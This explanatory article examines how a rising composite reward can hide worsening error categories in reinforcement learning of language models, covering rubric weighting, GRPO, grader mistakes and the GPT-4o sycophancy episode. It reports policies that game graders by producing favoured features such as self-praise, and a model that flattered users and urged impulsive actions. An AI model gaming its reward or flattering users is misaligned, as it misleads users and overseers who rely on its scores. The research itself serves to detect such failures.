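# How a rising total reward score can hide worsening errors of particular kinds

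## How a combined score can hide a loss

Companies train language models in stages. A model first learns to predict the text in a very large collection. Later stages train it to give answers that people want, and one of the main methods is reinforcement learning. In this method, the model writes answers, a grader (a program, often another language model) scores them, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The score is called the reward. The model being trained is called the policy, and the model as it was before reinforcement learning is called the base model.

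A simple check can score the answer to a mathematics problem with a known solution, or a program that has to pass a set of tests. Medical questions have no such check. An answer can be accurate but omit an important warning, or be complete but include an invented dose. So developers usually score several qualities and combine them into one number, the composite score or total. A hidden regression occurs when an error category gets worse while the total stays level or rises. An error category is a defined kind of mistake that someone can count separately, such as an unsupported claim or a security flaw.

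The reward is always a stand-in for what developers want. Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains that optimizing a stand-in hard enough usually improves the real goal at first and then makes it worse. Hidden regressions overlap with that problem, but they can also appear when every individual score is correct, because of how the scores are combined.

### From a checklist to a reward

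The checklist behind such a reward is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that usually applies to one prompt only. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each medical or scientific question, working from a reference answer. Each criterion got a label, and each label a weight: 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfall. (The pitfalls have positive wording, such as "avoids misinformation", so a good answer earns the points.) A grader then decides, yes or no, whether an answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the weighted average of those verdicts:

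reward = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

Here w is a criterion's weight, and c is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if not. If a rubric has one criterion of each label, an answer that contains misinformation but meets the other three criteria scores 2.0 out of 2.9, or about 0.69.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the grader the whole rubric and asking for a single rating. This did somewhat better in their tests, but it leaves no scores for individual criteria to inspect afterwards. The weighted average is still common. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) uses it with weights of 3 for hard criteria and 1 for soft ones.

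### From a reward to a change in the model

A reward of 0.69 means little until there is something to compare it with. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the training method in most of this work, gets its comparison from the policy itself. For each prompt the policy writes a group of answers, 16 of them in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues, and the grader scores them all. Each answer then receives an advantage, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, define as

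advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. The standard version applies the same advantage to every word of the answer, in both the good parts and the bad parts.

*CriPO* (Xia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which four answers are scored on four criteria worth 3, 3, 1 and 1 points. Their rewards are 6, 4, 4 and 3. The mean is 4.25 and the standard deviation about 1.09, so the advantages are +1.61, −0.23, −0.23 and −1.15. The two answers that scored 4 were the only ones to meet a particular one-point criterion. Both have negative advantages, so the update makes the passages that met it less likely. When the team trained a 4-billion-parameter model on medical questions, more than 25% of samples contained at least one criterion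 that training penalized or ignored in this way.

Adding rewards together can also discard information before the answers are compared. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, describe a case with two yes-or-no rewards and three answers. Two answers earn only one of the rewards, and the third earns only the other. Each answer has a total of 1 and so gets an advantage of zero. The update therefore doesn't favor any of them, even if one reward stands for accuracy and the other for formatting.

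### What the total leaves out

The criteria in a rubric are too many and too specific to follow one by one, so it helps to sort them into categories. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, show that for any one prompt the total is then exactly the weighted mean of the category scores, where each category's weight is its share of the rubric's points. If those weights stay the same from prompt to prompt, the same holds for averages over a whole test set. Write p for the share of answers that pass a category. Subtract the total before training from the total after it, and the result is

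change in total = w₁ × (change in p₁) + w₂ × (change in p₂) + …

Suppose a developer scores answers on four categories before and after a round of training. The categories' weights add up to 1.

| Category (invented) | Weight | Pass rate before | Pass rate after | Effect on total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covers the needed content | 0.4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | +0.060 |
| Follows the instructions | 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.65 | +0.045 |
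| Is clearly organized | 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.000 |
| Makes no unsupported claim | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.60 | −0.030 |
| Total | 1.0 | 0.620 | 0.695 | +0.075 |

The share of answers with a made-up or otherwise unsupported claim rises from 10% to 40%. The total score still rises from 0.620 to 0.695, which looks like a good result.

If the last pass rate had fallen to zero, so that every answer contained an unsupported claim, the total would still have risen, to 0.635. With these weights and these gains in the other categories, no loss in the last category could pull the total below its old value.

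Training can lead to this result without any accident. Suppose the policy writes two answers to one prompt. The first covers everything, follows the instructions and reads well, but it contains an invented fact. It gets a reward of 0.9. The second is just as well organized, follows the instructions equally well and contains no invented facts, but it leaves out some needed content and gets 0.6. GRPO makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely.

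Offsetting changes also occur outside training. *Do You Miss the Nights We Spent Crafting Figures?* (2026) compares ratings of 369 figures on six dimensions before and after revision. The mean score stayed the same for 102 figures, but in 23 of those, at least one dimension improved while another got worse.

The change in a category's pass rate is also a net figure. A rise from 60% to 75% might mean that training fixed 15 answers in a hundred, or that it fixed 25 and broke 10 that had been right. *Consolidating Rewarded Perturbations for LLM Post-Training* (2026) checks for such losses by going through mathematics tests example by example. It counts a problem as a regression if the base model solved it and the adapted model gets it wrong.

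### Outweighed, misjudged or never scored

In the invented example, the grader correctly scored the category that got worse, but gains elsewhere outweighed the loss in the combined score. Anyone who prints the four pass rates will see the loss.

Xia, Xu and Shi measured a case of this while training a model on chat prompts. The total rubric reward kept rising while the score on conciseness criteria steadily fell, and the average answer grew in length from 3,744 to 5,180 between training steps 400 and 600. Splitting the total into five broad categories didn't quite reveal the loss, because conciseness made up a third of the weight of "communication style", and that category as a whole went flat rather than falling. A category that is too broad can therefore hide a loss, just as the total does.

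The official weights don't fully determine which goals outweigh others. Liu and colleagues found that when one goal is much easier than the others, a model often concentrates on the easy one regardless of the weights.

The grader can instead score a category wrongly, giving credit that answers haven't earned, so that the pass rate entering the sum is false. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) calls this verifier failure and measures it separately from flaws in the rubric. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) gives an example from a production system in which the prompt changed but the model did not. The revised prompt raised the grader's pass rate for the system's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by copying vocabulary the grader favored. The system's precision at identifying defects, which was its actual job,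 did not change. Nothing got worse in that case, but the same 80% could have hidden a real loss. Reporting the category scores separately would not reveal such a loss, because those scores are themselves wrong. The answers have to be graded again by a better method.

The remaining possibility is that no criterion covers the error, which amounts to giving it a weight of zero. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tested this directly by editing a model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recording how the reward changed. Rewording an answer without changing its meaning moved the reward by about one point. Adding a recommendation for a needless, high-risk medical test raised it by 0.3 points. No criterion forbade needless tests, so the reward did not reflect the harm. Such gaps are to be expected, because in the rubrics that Xia, Xu and Shi examined, each prompt's checklist covered only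 two to five broad dimensions of quality. Breaking down the reward data cannot reveal an unscored error, so finding one takes a new criterion or a reader who notices it.

### When the prompts change

The formula for the change in the total assumes that both measurements use the same mix of prompts. If the mix changes, the total can rise while the average score for every kind of prompt falls. This is a form of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend in a whole population disappears or reverses within each of its subgroups.

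In another invented case, a model passes 90% of routine questions and 50% of difficult ones, so it scores 0.70 on a test with equal numbers of each. After training, it passes 85% of the routine questions and 45% of the difficult ones. But 80% of the questions on the second test are routine, so its score rises to 0.8 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.45 = 0.77. On the original mix, the score would have fallen 5 points to 0.65, but the easier mix added 12 points.

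The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) describes a real example from early in the Covid-19 pandemic, when the fatality rate among known cases was higher in Italy than in China overall, even though it was higher in China within every age group. According to the entry, such reversals cannot happen when the subgroups appear in the same proportions on both sides of the comparison. Testing both versions of a model on one fixed set of prompts meets this condition.

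Using a fixed test set doesn't prevent gains on some questions from offsetting losses on others, an effect that is easy to confuse with a change in the mix of questions. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three models to show less gender bias and tested them on a benchmark of questions about stereotypes. Half of the questions give too little information to answer, so the right response is "unknown". Combined results across both halves improved for most of the benchmark's groups, but on the unanswerable half, accuracy on questions about physical appearance fell significantly in all three models. The split between the halves was the same before and after training, so the combined results hid this loss because gains on the other half offset it, not because the mix changed.

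### Losses that are not hidden, and losses that are not real

Developers sometimes accept a loss deliberately. While training DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, Guo and colleagues found that it mixed languages in its reasoning, so they added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. Their tests showed that this slightly lowered performance, but they kept the reward because people found the result more readable. As in a hidden regression, a loss on one measure came with a gain on another, but here the researchers measured the loss, published it and explained why they accepted it. If the invented developer had reported the jump from 10% to 40% and defended it, that would also be an open trade-off, though probably a bad one.

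Other apparent losses are only noise. If the 10% and 40% came from ten answers each time, they are one failure and then four, a difference chance could easily produce. With a hundred answers each time, the same gap is about five times its standard error and very unlikely to be luck. Training adds randomness too, so *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* repeats its main training runs with three random seeds. Its rewording test also helps identify noise, because it shows how much the reward changes when only the wording does.

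The grader can change as well. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how older and newer versions of the same grading models scored one fixed set of research proposals. With one pair of versions, 59% of the proposals in the top 30% were replaced by others. A drop in a category's score after a grader update may therefore be due entirely to the update.

Even when noise and grader changes have been ruled out, people disagree about what a real loss in one category means and what causes it. Some defend the single total because someone has to decide how much of one quality is worth giving up for another, and a single number can in principle (as Wahi grants) rank answers just as the task requires. Others blame graders that give credit for things that aren't there and checklists that leave out criteria. Still others blame the addition itself, because points from easy criteria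 make up for points lost on the one that matters.

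## The case for one total score

A developer with two versions of a model usually has to pick one to release. The choice is easy if the new version is better on every quality, but more often it is better on some and worse on others. The developer then can't choose using four separate pass rates until someone decides how much each one matters.

A developer who sets weights makes that decision in advance. In the invented example with four categories, covering the needed content had a weight of 0.4 and making no unsupported claim had a weight of 0.1. A developer who adopts those weights accepts 4 more answers in 100 with an unsupported claim in exchange for 1 more in 100 that covers the needed content. That is probably a terrible trade-off, but a defender of totals would say that the fault lies in the weights, which are easy to change. If the developer had given unsupported claims any weight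 above 0.28 and reduced the other three weights in proportion, the same training run would have lowered the total.

A team that compares the four pass rates without setting weights still has to decide how large a drop in one is acceptable for a gain in another. If it ships the new version, it has made that decision without writing it down, and next month's team may decide differently.

Training needs a single number even more than a release decision does, because GRPO has to rank the answers to each prompt. If one answer scores higher on two criteria and another scores higher on two different ones, GRPO can't rank them without combining the scores.

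### Why a loss can be efficient

Pareto optimality is a standard way for economists and engineers to describe choices among several goals. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines one policy as dominating another if it does at least as well on every objective and strictly better on at least one. A policy is Pareto optimal if no available policy dominates it. Any available policy that does better than it on one objective therefore does worse on another.

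Any policy that maximizes a weighted sum of category scores is Pareto optimal if every weight is above zero. Suppose another policy dominated it, scoring at least as high in every category and higher in at least one. With positive weights, that policy would also have a higher sum, which contradicts the assumption that the first policy's sum was the highest. *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026) uses this as a classical result. It may not hold if a weight is zero. For example, if invented facts have no weight, a policy can invent them for no benefit and still have the highest sum.

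So a lower score in one category can be part of an efficient tradeoff. For example, the base model may make few unsupported claims because it says little, and every policy with much better coverage may make a few more.

The theorem applies to the policy with the highest possible sum, and real training stops short of that, so the theorem doesn't show that any particular fall was efficient. Suppose the hypothetical developer could have had the same gains in coverage and instruction following with unsupported claims in 15% of answers rather than 40%. Then most of the loss was unnecessary, even though the total rose. Some summarization models trained on a composite score have improved on every dimension, so losses aren't inevitable.

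*Computing the Exact Pareto Front in Average-Cost Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes* (2026) proves the same result for any way of combining scores that always improves when one objective improves and the others stay the same. This includes a formula that penalizes a very low score in any one category much more heavily than a weighted average does, so the theorem also doesn't favor adding scores over other ways of combining them.

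### Can one number express any goal?

The broader claim behind a single total is that one number can express what a developer wants. In *Reward is enough*, Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) proposed that intelligence and its abilities can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. Their reward is a scalar, or single number, which they note can represent a weighted combination of objectives. They distinguish their proposal from the older reward hypothesis, which holds that every goal can be expressed as maximizing the expected sum of such a reward. The older hypothesis is the one that matters for totals, because if it is right, some total ranks policies exactly as the developer would.

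Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, reply that some priorities cannot be written as one number. Their example is a lexicographic ordering. A developer with such priorities would compare two policies on invented facts first and look at coverage only to break a tie, so no gain in coverage could make up for more invented facts. They also argue that an agent which keeps its rewards separate can adapt quickly when priorities change, and that maximizing one number raises the risk of unsafe behavior. But they too describe an agent as maximizing some measure of utility that captures the desired trade-offs. They accept that choosing requires a ranking, but they reject the assumption that a weighted sum always provides the right one, and the practice of discarding the separate scores before anyone has chosen.

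Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, worked out exactly what has to be true of a goal for one reward to express it. They treat a goal as a set of preferences, and the preferences have to satisfy five axioms:

- **Completeness:** for any two options, one is better or they are equally good.
- **Transitivity:** if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then A is at least as good as C.
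- **Independence:** mixing both options with the same third option, in the same proportion, doesn't change which is better.
- **Continuity:** if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
- **Temporal indifference:** this governs how the value of later rewards carries back to earlier steps, and it matters less when a grader scores a finished answer once.

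Completeness is easy to doubt because some goals may be incomparable. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis has to reject that possibility.

For error categories, the important problem is continuity. Bowling and colleagues show that a goal with a limit attached can violate it. Suppose a developer wants as much coverage as possible with unsupported claims in no more than 10% of answers. Policy A covers the needed content in 80% of answers and policy B in 50%, and both are exactly at the limit. Policy C covers it in 90% but makes unsupported claims in 40%. The developer prefers A to B and B to C. A mixture of A and C that uses C for even one answer in a thousand is over the limit, so it ranks below B. Without C, the mixture is just A, which ranks above B. Continuity requires some mixture of A and C to be exactly as good as B,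 and none is, so no single expected reward can reproduce these preferences.

A defender of totals can answer that the developer's preferences are odd, because the developer ranks a rate of 10.1% as worse than a rate of 10% however much coverage is gained. Few people who set a limit believe quite that. Still, developers often announce limits, and a weighted sum of averages does not enforce them.

### One overall judgment against a weighted sum

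A grader can also produce a single total by giving one overall rating for a whole rubric, instead of scoring each criterion and adding the scores with fixed weights. Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with each method, and the overall rating did somewhat better. They tested the models on HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations scored against criteria written by physicians, and on multiple-choice science questions. Training with the overall rating improved the HealthBench score by up to 31% in relative terms, compared with training with a grader that gave a rating without any rubric. The team judged that fixed weighted sums offer more control and are easier to interpret, but can be brittle.

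Another experiment, on 1,000 HealthBench prompts held out from training, suggests that the exact weights matter less than one might expect. Models trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%. Removing the labels that mark a criterion as Essential or Optional gave 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left the score at 37.2%. Keeping only the Essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%.

These results give some support to using a total, because they suggest that having a broad list of criteria matters more than whether a weight is 0.7 or 0.9. But the results are themselves overall scores, and the score could still have been 37.2% if dropping the pitfalls had led to more invented doses and slightly better coverage. The team also suspected that its machine-written pitfalls were too vague to penalize bad answers properly, in which case removing them would change little.

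### Errors in the reward that do no harm

Every reward contains errors. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that many of these errors are harmless and a few are useful, whereas critics of total scores sometimes treat them all as harmful. They compare the reward used in training with a "ground truth" reward that captures what the developer wants, and ask which differences slow improvement on the ground truth reward.

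If the grader misscores a poor answer but the score is still below the policy's average, training generally still makes the answer less likely. An error on an answer that the policy hardly ever writes also has almost no effect. The helpful errors involve mediocre answers. How fast an answer's probability grows depends on its advantage multiplied by how often the policy already writes it, so a common answer with a decent reward can gain probability faster than a rare answer with an excellent one. Once the policy writes the mediocre answer nearly every time, training almost stops.

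In a simulation, the team gave the best answer a reward of 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1. The policy stalled on the mediocre answer. When they wrongly scored the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moved straight to the best one. They prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the policy's initial chance of giving the best answer is low enough. The proof assumes a single prompt, a simple kind of policy and exact knowledge of the direction of improvement.

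It is harder to tell in advance which errors are harmless. The team trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and devised a measure of reward accuracy that does not penalize errors that are harmless under their theory. This measure usually predicted the results of training better than ordinary accuracy did, but the correlation stayed below 0.4.

This work supports the case for totals less than it first appears to. The ground truth reward is also a single number, so an error that is harmless by this standard could still make insecure code more common if something else improved enough to compensate. One of the experiments is also evidence against adding up partial credit. The team trained Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints in each answer, such as starting with a verb. One version of the reward gave 0.5 for each constraint met, and the other gave 1 only if the answer met both.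 When one constraint was much easier at the start, partial credit could lead the model to learn only that one, while the all-or-nothing reward could lead it to learn both. When the two were about equally easy, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, partial credit taught both constraints quickly despite a large initial gap in difficulty.

### Weights that nobody chose as prices

The argument from exchange rates works only if developers chose the weights as exchange rates, and they often choose them for other reasons. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) describes training search agents with a reward for the final answer and a bonus of up to 0.25 for progress in finding the right documents. The researchers picked 0.25 so that the bonus could separate attempts with similar answers without lifting a completely wrong answer above a perfect one. They also tried several values on saved attempts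 (3,840 in the main sample) to see how the bonus changed rankings and advantages. This is careful engineering, but it doesn't measure how much accuracy a user would give up for better document retrieval.

Sometimes the weights contradict the developer's own definitions. Gunjal and colleagues told the model that wrote their medical rubrics to mark a criterion Essential if an answer without it would be invalid. But they weighted Essential criteria at 1.0 and Important ones at 0.7. An answer that misses one Essential criterion but meets two extra Important ones therefore scores higher than an answer that meets the Essential criterion and misses those two, even though the first answer is invalid by their definition.

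Even deliberately chosen weights may not have the expected effect. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, trained the model Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with separate rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clarity. GRPO produced an average accuracy of 0.832 with half the weight on accuracy and 0.837 with a quarter. These are averages over the checkpoints in each run that no other checkpoint dominated. A weight sets how much the total reward falls when one score drops, but the model's final score on each quality also depends on how easily it can learn that quality, as Liu and colleagues found with easy and hard goals.

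### Trade-offs that a sum cannot reach

Choosing the weights well doesn't always help, because some efficient policies don't have the highest sum under any weights. Three invented policies show this. Coverage here is the share of answers that include the needed content, and faithfulness is the share in which the source supports every claim.

| Policy | Coverage | Faithfulness | Total with 0.3 on coverage | Total with 0.5 on coverage | Total with 0.7 on coverage |
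|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| B | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| C | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

None of the three dominates another, so all are Pareto optimal. A developer who can't accept a score of 0.50 on either quality would want B. But B beats A only if coverage has a weight below 0.375, and it beats C only if coverage has a weight above 0.625. No weight meets both conditions, because B lies below the straight line between A and C on a graph of the two scores.

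A serious objection to this example is that the developer could use A for a random half of the prompts and C for the other half. The average would then be 0.70 on both qualities, which dominates B. Qiu and colleagues explain that weighted sums can reach every Pareto optimal policy when policies may randomize in this way, and give a counterexample for policies that may not. Language models do sample their answers at random, so in principle weighted sums can reach all of their Pareto optimal policies.

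This works less well in practice. With equal weights, A, C and every mixture of them score 0.70, so maximizing the sum does not favor the balanced mixture over either extreme. A person who asks one question also gets one answer, not the average of two policies. Lu and colleagues add that training adjusts a model's parameters, which map onto the scores so irregularly that no fixed set of weights will find the best trade-offs.

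They therefore changed the strength of the reward during training, increasing it when a checkpoint reached a new efficient combination. In the GRPO run that put the most weight on accuracy, this raised average accuracy from 0.832 to 0.850, cut average length from 701 to 619 tokens and slightly improved clarity. In the run with equal weights, accuracy fell from 0.832 to 0.825. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports trying a more radical alternative, nonlinear combinations that could in theory reach the dents, but encountering training failures, including updates too noisy for the method to control. The plain sum is comparatively easy to train on, an advantage that the theory leaves out.

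### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented test of this view outside a laboratory is an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in OpenAI's ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good advice. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened.

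OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals with different weights. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, a kind of feedback that Silver and colleagues had listed as a possible reward. It also included changes meant to make better use of memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift because users sometimes favor agreeable answers.

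Before release, offline evaluations, which run a model on fixed sets of test prompts, generally looked good. In A/B tests, which give a small number of users the new version and compare their reactions, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, though several were more concerned about its tone and style than about sycophancy. OpenAI's release process had no evaluation for sycophancy, even though its published guidelines for model behavior discouraged it. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the favorable test results and decided to release the new version.

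The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI knew something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said its decision to launch "was the wrong call."

Part of this story fits the case against totals. If OpenAI's assessment is correct, a new source of reward weakened an older one that had been limiting a particular fault, and the model got worse in that respect while its scores looked good. Lambert (2025) similarly argues in *Sycophancy and the art of the model* that reinforcement learning with several rewards will always optimize the simplest one. OpenAI didn't publish the weights or any experiment that removed the new signal, so it is uncertain how much of the change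 came from that signal.

Splitting the results into categories would not have caught the problem, because sycophancy wasn't one of the categories. Lambert similarly observes that a company with so many measurements can easily think them complete and discount whatever it hasn't measured. The case is therefore evidence against narrow measurement at least as much as against totals. A defender of totals could even argue that a total would have worked if it had included a well-measured sycophancy score at a sensible weight.

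OpenAI instead began adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process. It also committed to treating problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, based on human judgment if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. The new rule is meant to stop high user approval from outweighing a known fault, as it can in a weighted sum.

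## The view that graders and checklists are at fault

No total could have shown the sycophancy in the GPT-4o update, because nobody had scored sycophancy. Another view of hidden regressions, based on cases like this one, is that adding up criteria is harmless as long as the grader judges each criterion correctly and the checklist is complete. On this view, if a model gets worse while its total rises, either the grader gave credit that the answers didn't earn or the checklist left something out.

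*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) provides a mathematical basis for the part about checklists. It models a person who cares about several attributes of the world and an AI system whose objective includes only some of them. The attributes compete for limited resources. If the optimization settles on a final state, every attribute missing from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value, because any resources left there could still be used to increase an attribute that the objective includes.

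One example is a system that recommends content. The designer's real goal is to maximize the sum of four scores, for advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being. The squares of the scores can add up to at most 100, so the best outcome is 5 on each, for a total of 20. A system that optimizes only revenue and engagement reaches about 7.1 on each and zero on the other two, for a total of about 14.1. Because the real goal is a plain sum, the loss comes entirely from leaving out diversity and community well-being.

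### Credit that answers didn't earn

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI ran the most detailed test of this view. They used GRPO to train the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts. The grader in each run was either GPT-4o-mini, which is cheap and relatively weak, or GPT-OSS-120B, which is stronger and costs much more to run. A panel of three leading models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) checked the results but played no part in the training. The panel and the training grader judged the same answers by the same rubrics, so any gap between their scores comes from the grader.

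Every 25 training steps, the team looked at the criteria that the training grader now marked as met but had not marked as met at the previous check. They called a new credit incorrect if all three panel models rejected it, and defined

exploitation rate = weight of incorrect new credits / weight of all new credits

| Domain and training grader | Agreement with panel on base model's answers | Exploitation rate during training |
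|---|---|---|
| Medicine, weak grader | 82.9% | rose from 39% to 65% |
| Science, weak grader | 75.8% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Medicine, strong grader | 92.1% | stayed at 15–21% |
| Science, strong grader | 92.1% | stayed at 19–28% |

By the end of the medical run with the weak grader, about two thirds of the new credit was for things that no model on the panel could find in the answers.

A rising rate doesn't by itself prove that the policy was learning to fool the grader. The rate counts only new credits, and a grader that makes random mistakes will give some incorrect ones even if the policy doesn't change. Once real improvement slows, those mistakes make up a larger share of the new credits.

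The scores are better evidence. In the weak-grader medical run, the reward from GPT-4o-mini kept rising, while the panel's reward rose from 0.246 to about 0.38 and then fell to 0.36. On HealthBench, which uses its own criteria and another model as grader, the model's score similarly rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450, losing about a fifth of the gain. The model trained with the strong grader reached 0.319 and stayed close to that score. Exploitation rose about as much in policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters trained with the weak grader, so the problem isn't limited to very small models.

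Grading every criterion with three expensive models is often impractical, so the team devised a warning sign that needs no grader. The policy writes answers with the rubric in view, and the researchers compare how probable those answers are under the same policy with and without the rubric. This difference, which they call the self-internalization gap, shrinks as the policy learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. It tracked the panel's reward closely (correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and in the weak-grader runs it stopped improving midway through training. However, it doesn't identify which error category is getting worse.

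All of this depends on the panel being the better judge. The team tested this against about 3,200 expert verdicts in each domain, using macro-F1, a measure of agreement out of 100 that gives passes and fails equal weight. The panel models scored between 79.4 and 81.3. GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well, scoring 80.2 in medicine and 80.1 in science, so some of the 15–28% of new credits that the panel rejected in the strong-grader runs may be the panel's mistakes. GPT-4o-mini scored lower, at 76.3 and 74.5.

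A unanimous panel is also weaker evidence than three independent opinions would be, because model graders often make the same mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found this when it compared several graders. Mahmoud and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between runs.

### How graders get it wrong

The team collected 53,447 incorrect credits from the four runs and used language models to describe and sort them. Three kinds of mistake turned up about equally often:

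- **Partial credit for a compound criterion (36.0%).** The criterion asks for two things, or for at least three symptoms, and the answer gives only one.
- **Treating the implicit as explicit (34.6%).** The grader infers a claim that the answer never makes, or accepts a recommendation without the reason that the criterion asks for.
- **Loose matching (29.4%).** The answer is on the right topic, or mentions a related concept, but doesn't contain the specific claim.

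The weak grader made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but each kind made up nearly the same share of the total. A better grader seems to make the same kinds of mistakes less often.

*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) directly tested whether graders give credit for missing content. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent procedure and whether the schedule depends on the region. The rubric requires the model to ask where the patient lives. The answer only notes that guidelines differ between regions, but the grader marks the criterion as met.

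They took 1,000 answers that had received credit and had another model delete everything that a particular criterion required. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the deletion removed only generic statements, the figures were 93.1% and 95.0%. For GPT-4o-mini, deleting the required content therefore lowered the rate of credit by only 11 points more than deleting generic statements did. Training a policy with such a grader would do little to reinforce including the required content.

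### Changing only the grader

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-OSS-120B differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate any particular bias. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, created biases on purpose. They kept the rubrics and the ordinary grader the same but added 0.5 to the reward whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, phrases of blessing, self-praise or a particular format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets.

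In six of the eight settings, the policy learned to produce the feature, and the reward kept rising while the ordinary grader's score stalled or fell. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8 and a model trained without added bias scored 47.4. The one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1, so a single flaw in the grading left the model worse than before training. The policy usually found the bonus sooner if the feature already tended to appear in good answers. In the two settings where it didn't learn to produce the feature, it may have produced it too rarely for the bonus to affect training.

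A flat bonus of 0.5 is cruder than most real biases. The experiment shows that grader error alone can make a model worse, but not how often this happens in practice.

### Accurate on average, wrong where it matters

Choosing a grader by its overall accuracy can hide a category of errors, because that figure is also a kind of total. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRITICHACK*, show this with a robot arm that has to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. Its reward comes from Robometer, a model that estimates from camera images whether the robot has completed the task it was given.

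They measured Robometer's accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success gets a higher score than a randomly chosen failure. Guessing would give 0.5. In one group of experiments the AUROC was 0.813, which looks respectable. Against "wrong-object" failures alone, in which the robot opened a different drawer, it was 0.372, so Robometer usually gave the wrong drawer a higher score than the right one. The overall figure is an exact weighted average:

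overall AUROC = λ × (AUROC against wrong-object failures) + (1 − λ) × (AUROC against other failures)

Here λ is the share of failures that involve the wrong object. Most failures were attempts that made almost no progress, and Robometer recognized those easily. For example, if a quarter of the failures involved the wrong drawer and the AUROC against the other failures were 0.96, the overall AUROC would be 0.25 × 0.372 + 0.75 × 0.96 = 0.813.

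Training can make such failures more common even without a reversed ranking. From another starting policy, the overall AUROC was 0.850 and the wrong-object AUROC was 0.539, slightly better than chance. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%, but it also raised the wrong-object rate by 10.9 points, from 14.1%, which the success rate alone would not show.

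Wrong-drawer attempts had an average reward of 0.61, close to the 0.64 for successes. All attempts together averaged only 0.32, so training replaced poor attempts with both kinds. The team turned this into a check to run before training, in which they label the starting policy's attempts and see whether a kind of failure scores above the attempts it could replace. The check predicted correctly in all nine of their studies, and they made seven of those predictions in advance.

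There are no separate criteria here, so points gained on one can't make up for points lost on another. Correcting the reward was also enough to fix the problem. The team used the simulator to return every object not named in the instruction to its original position, then had Robometer score the resulting images. Training on this reward raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9. On a real robot, policies trained this way opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of 120 trials, compared with 24.2% for those trained on the original reward. This is good evidence that a better grader can remove a hidden regression, but the correction relied on a simulator, and writers of medical rubrics have no simulator in which to undo false claims.

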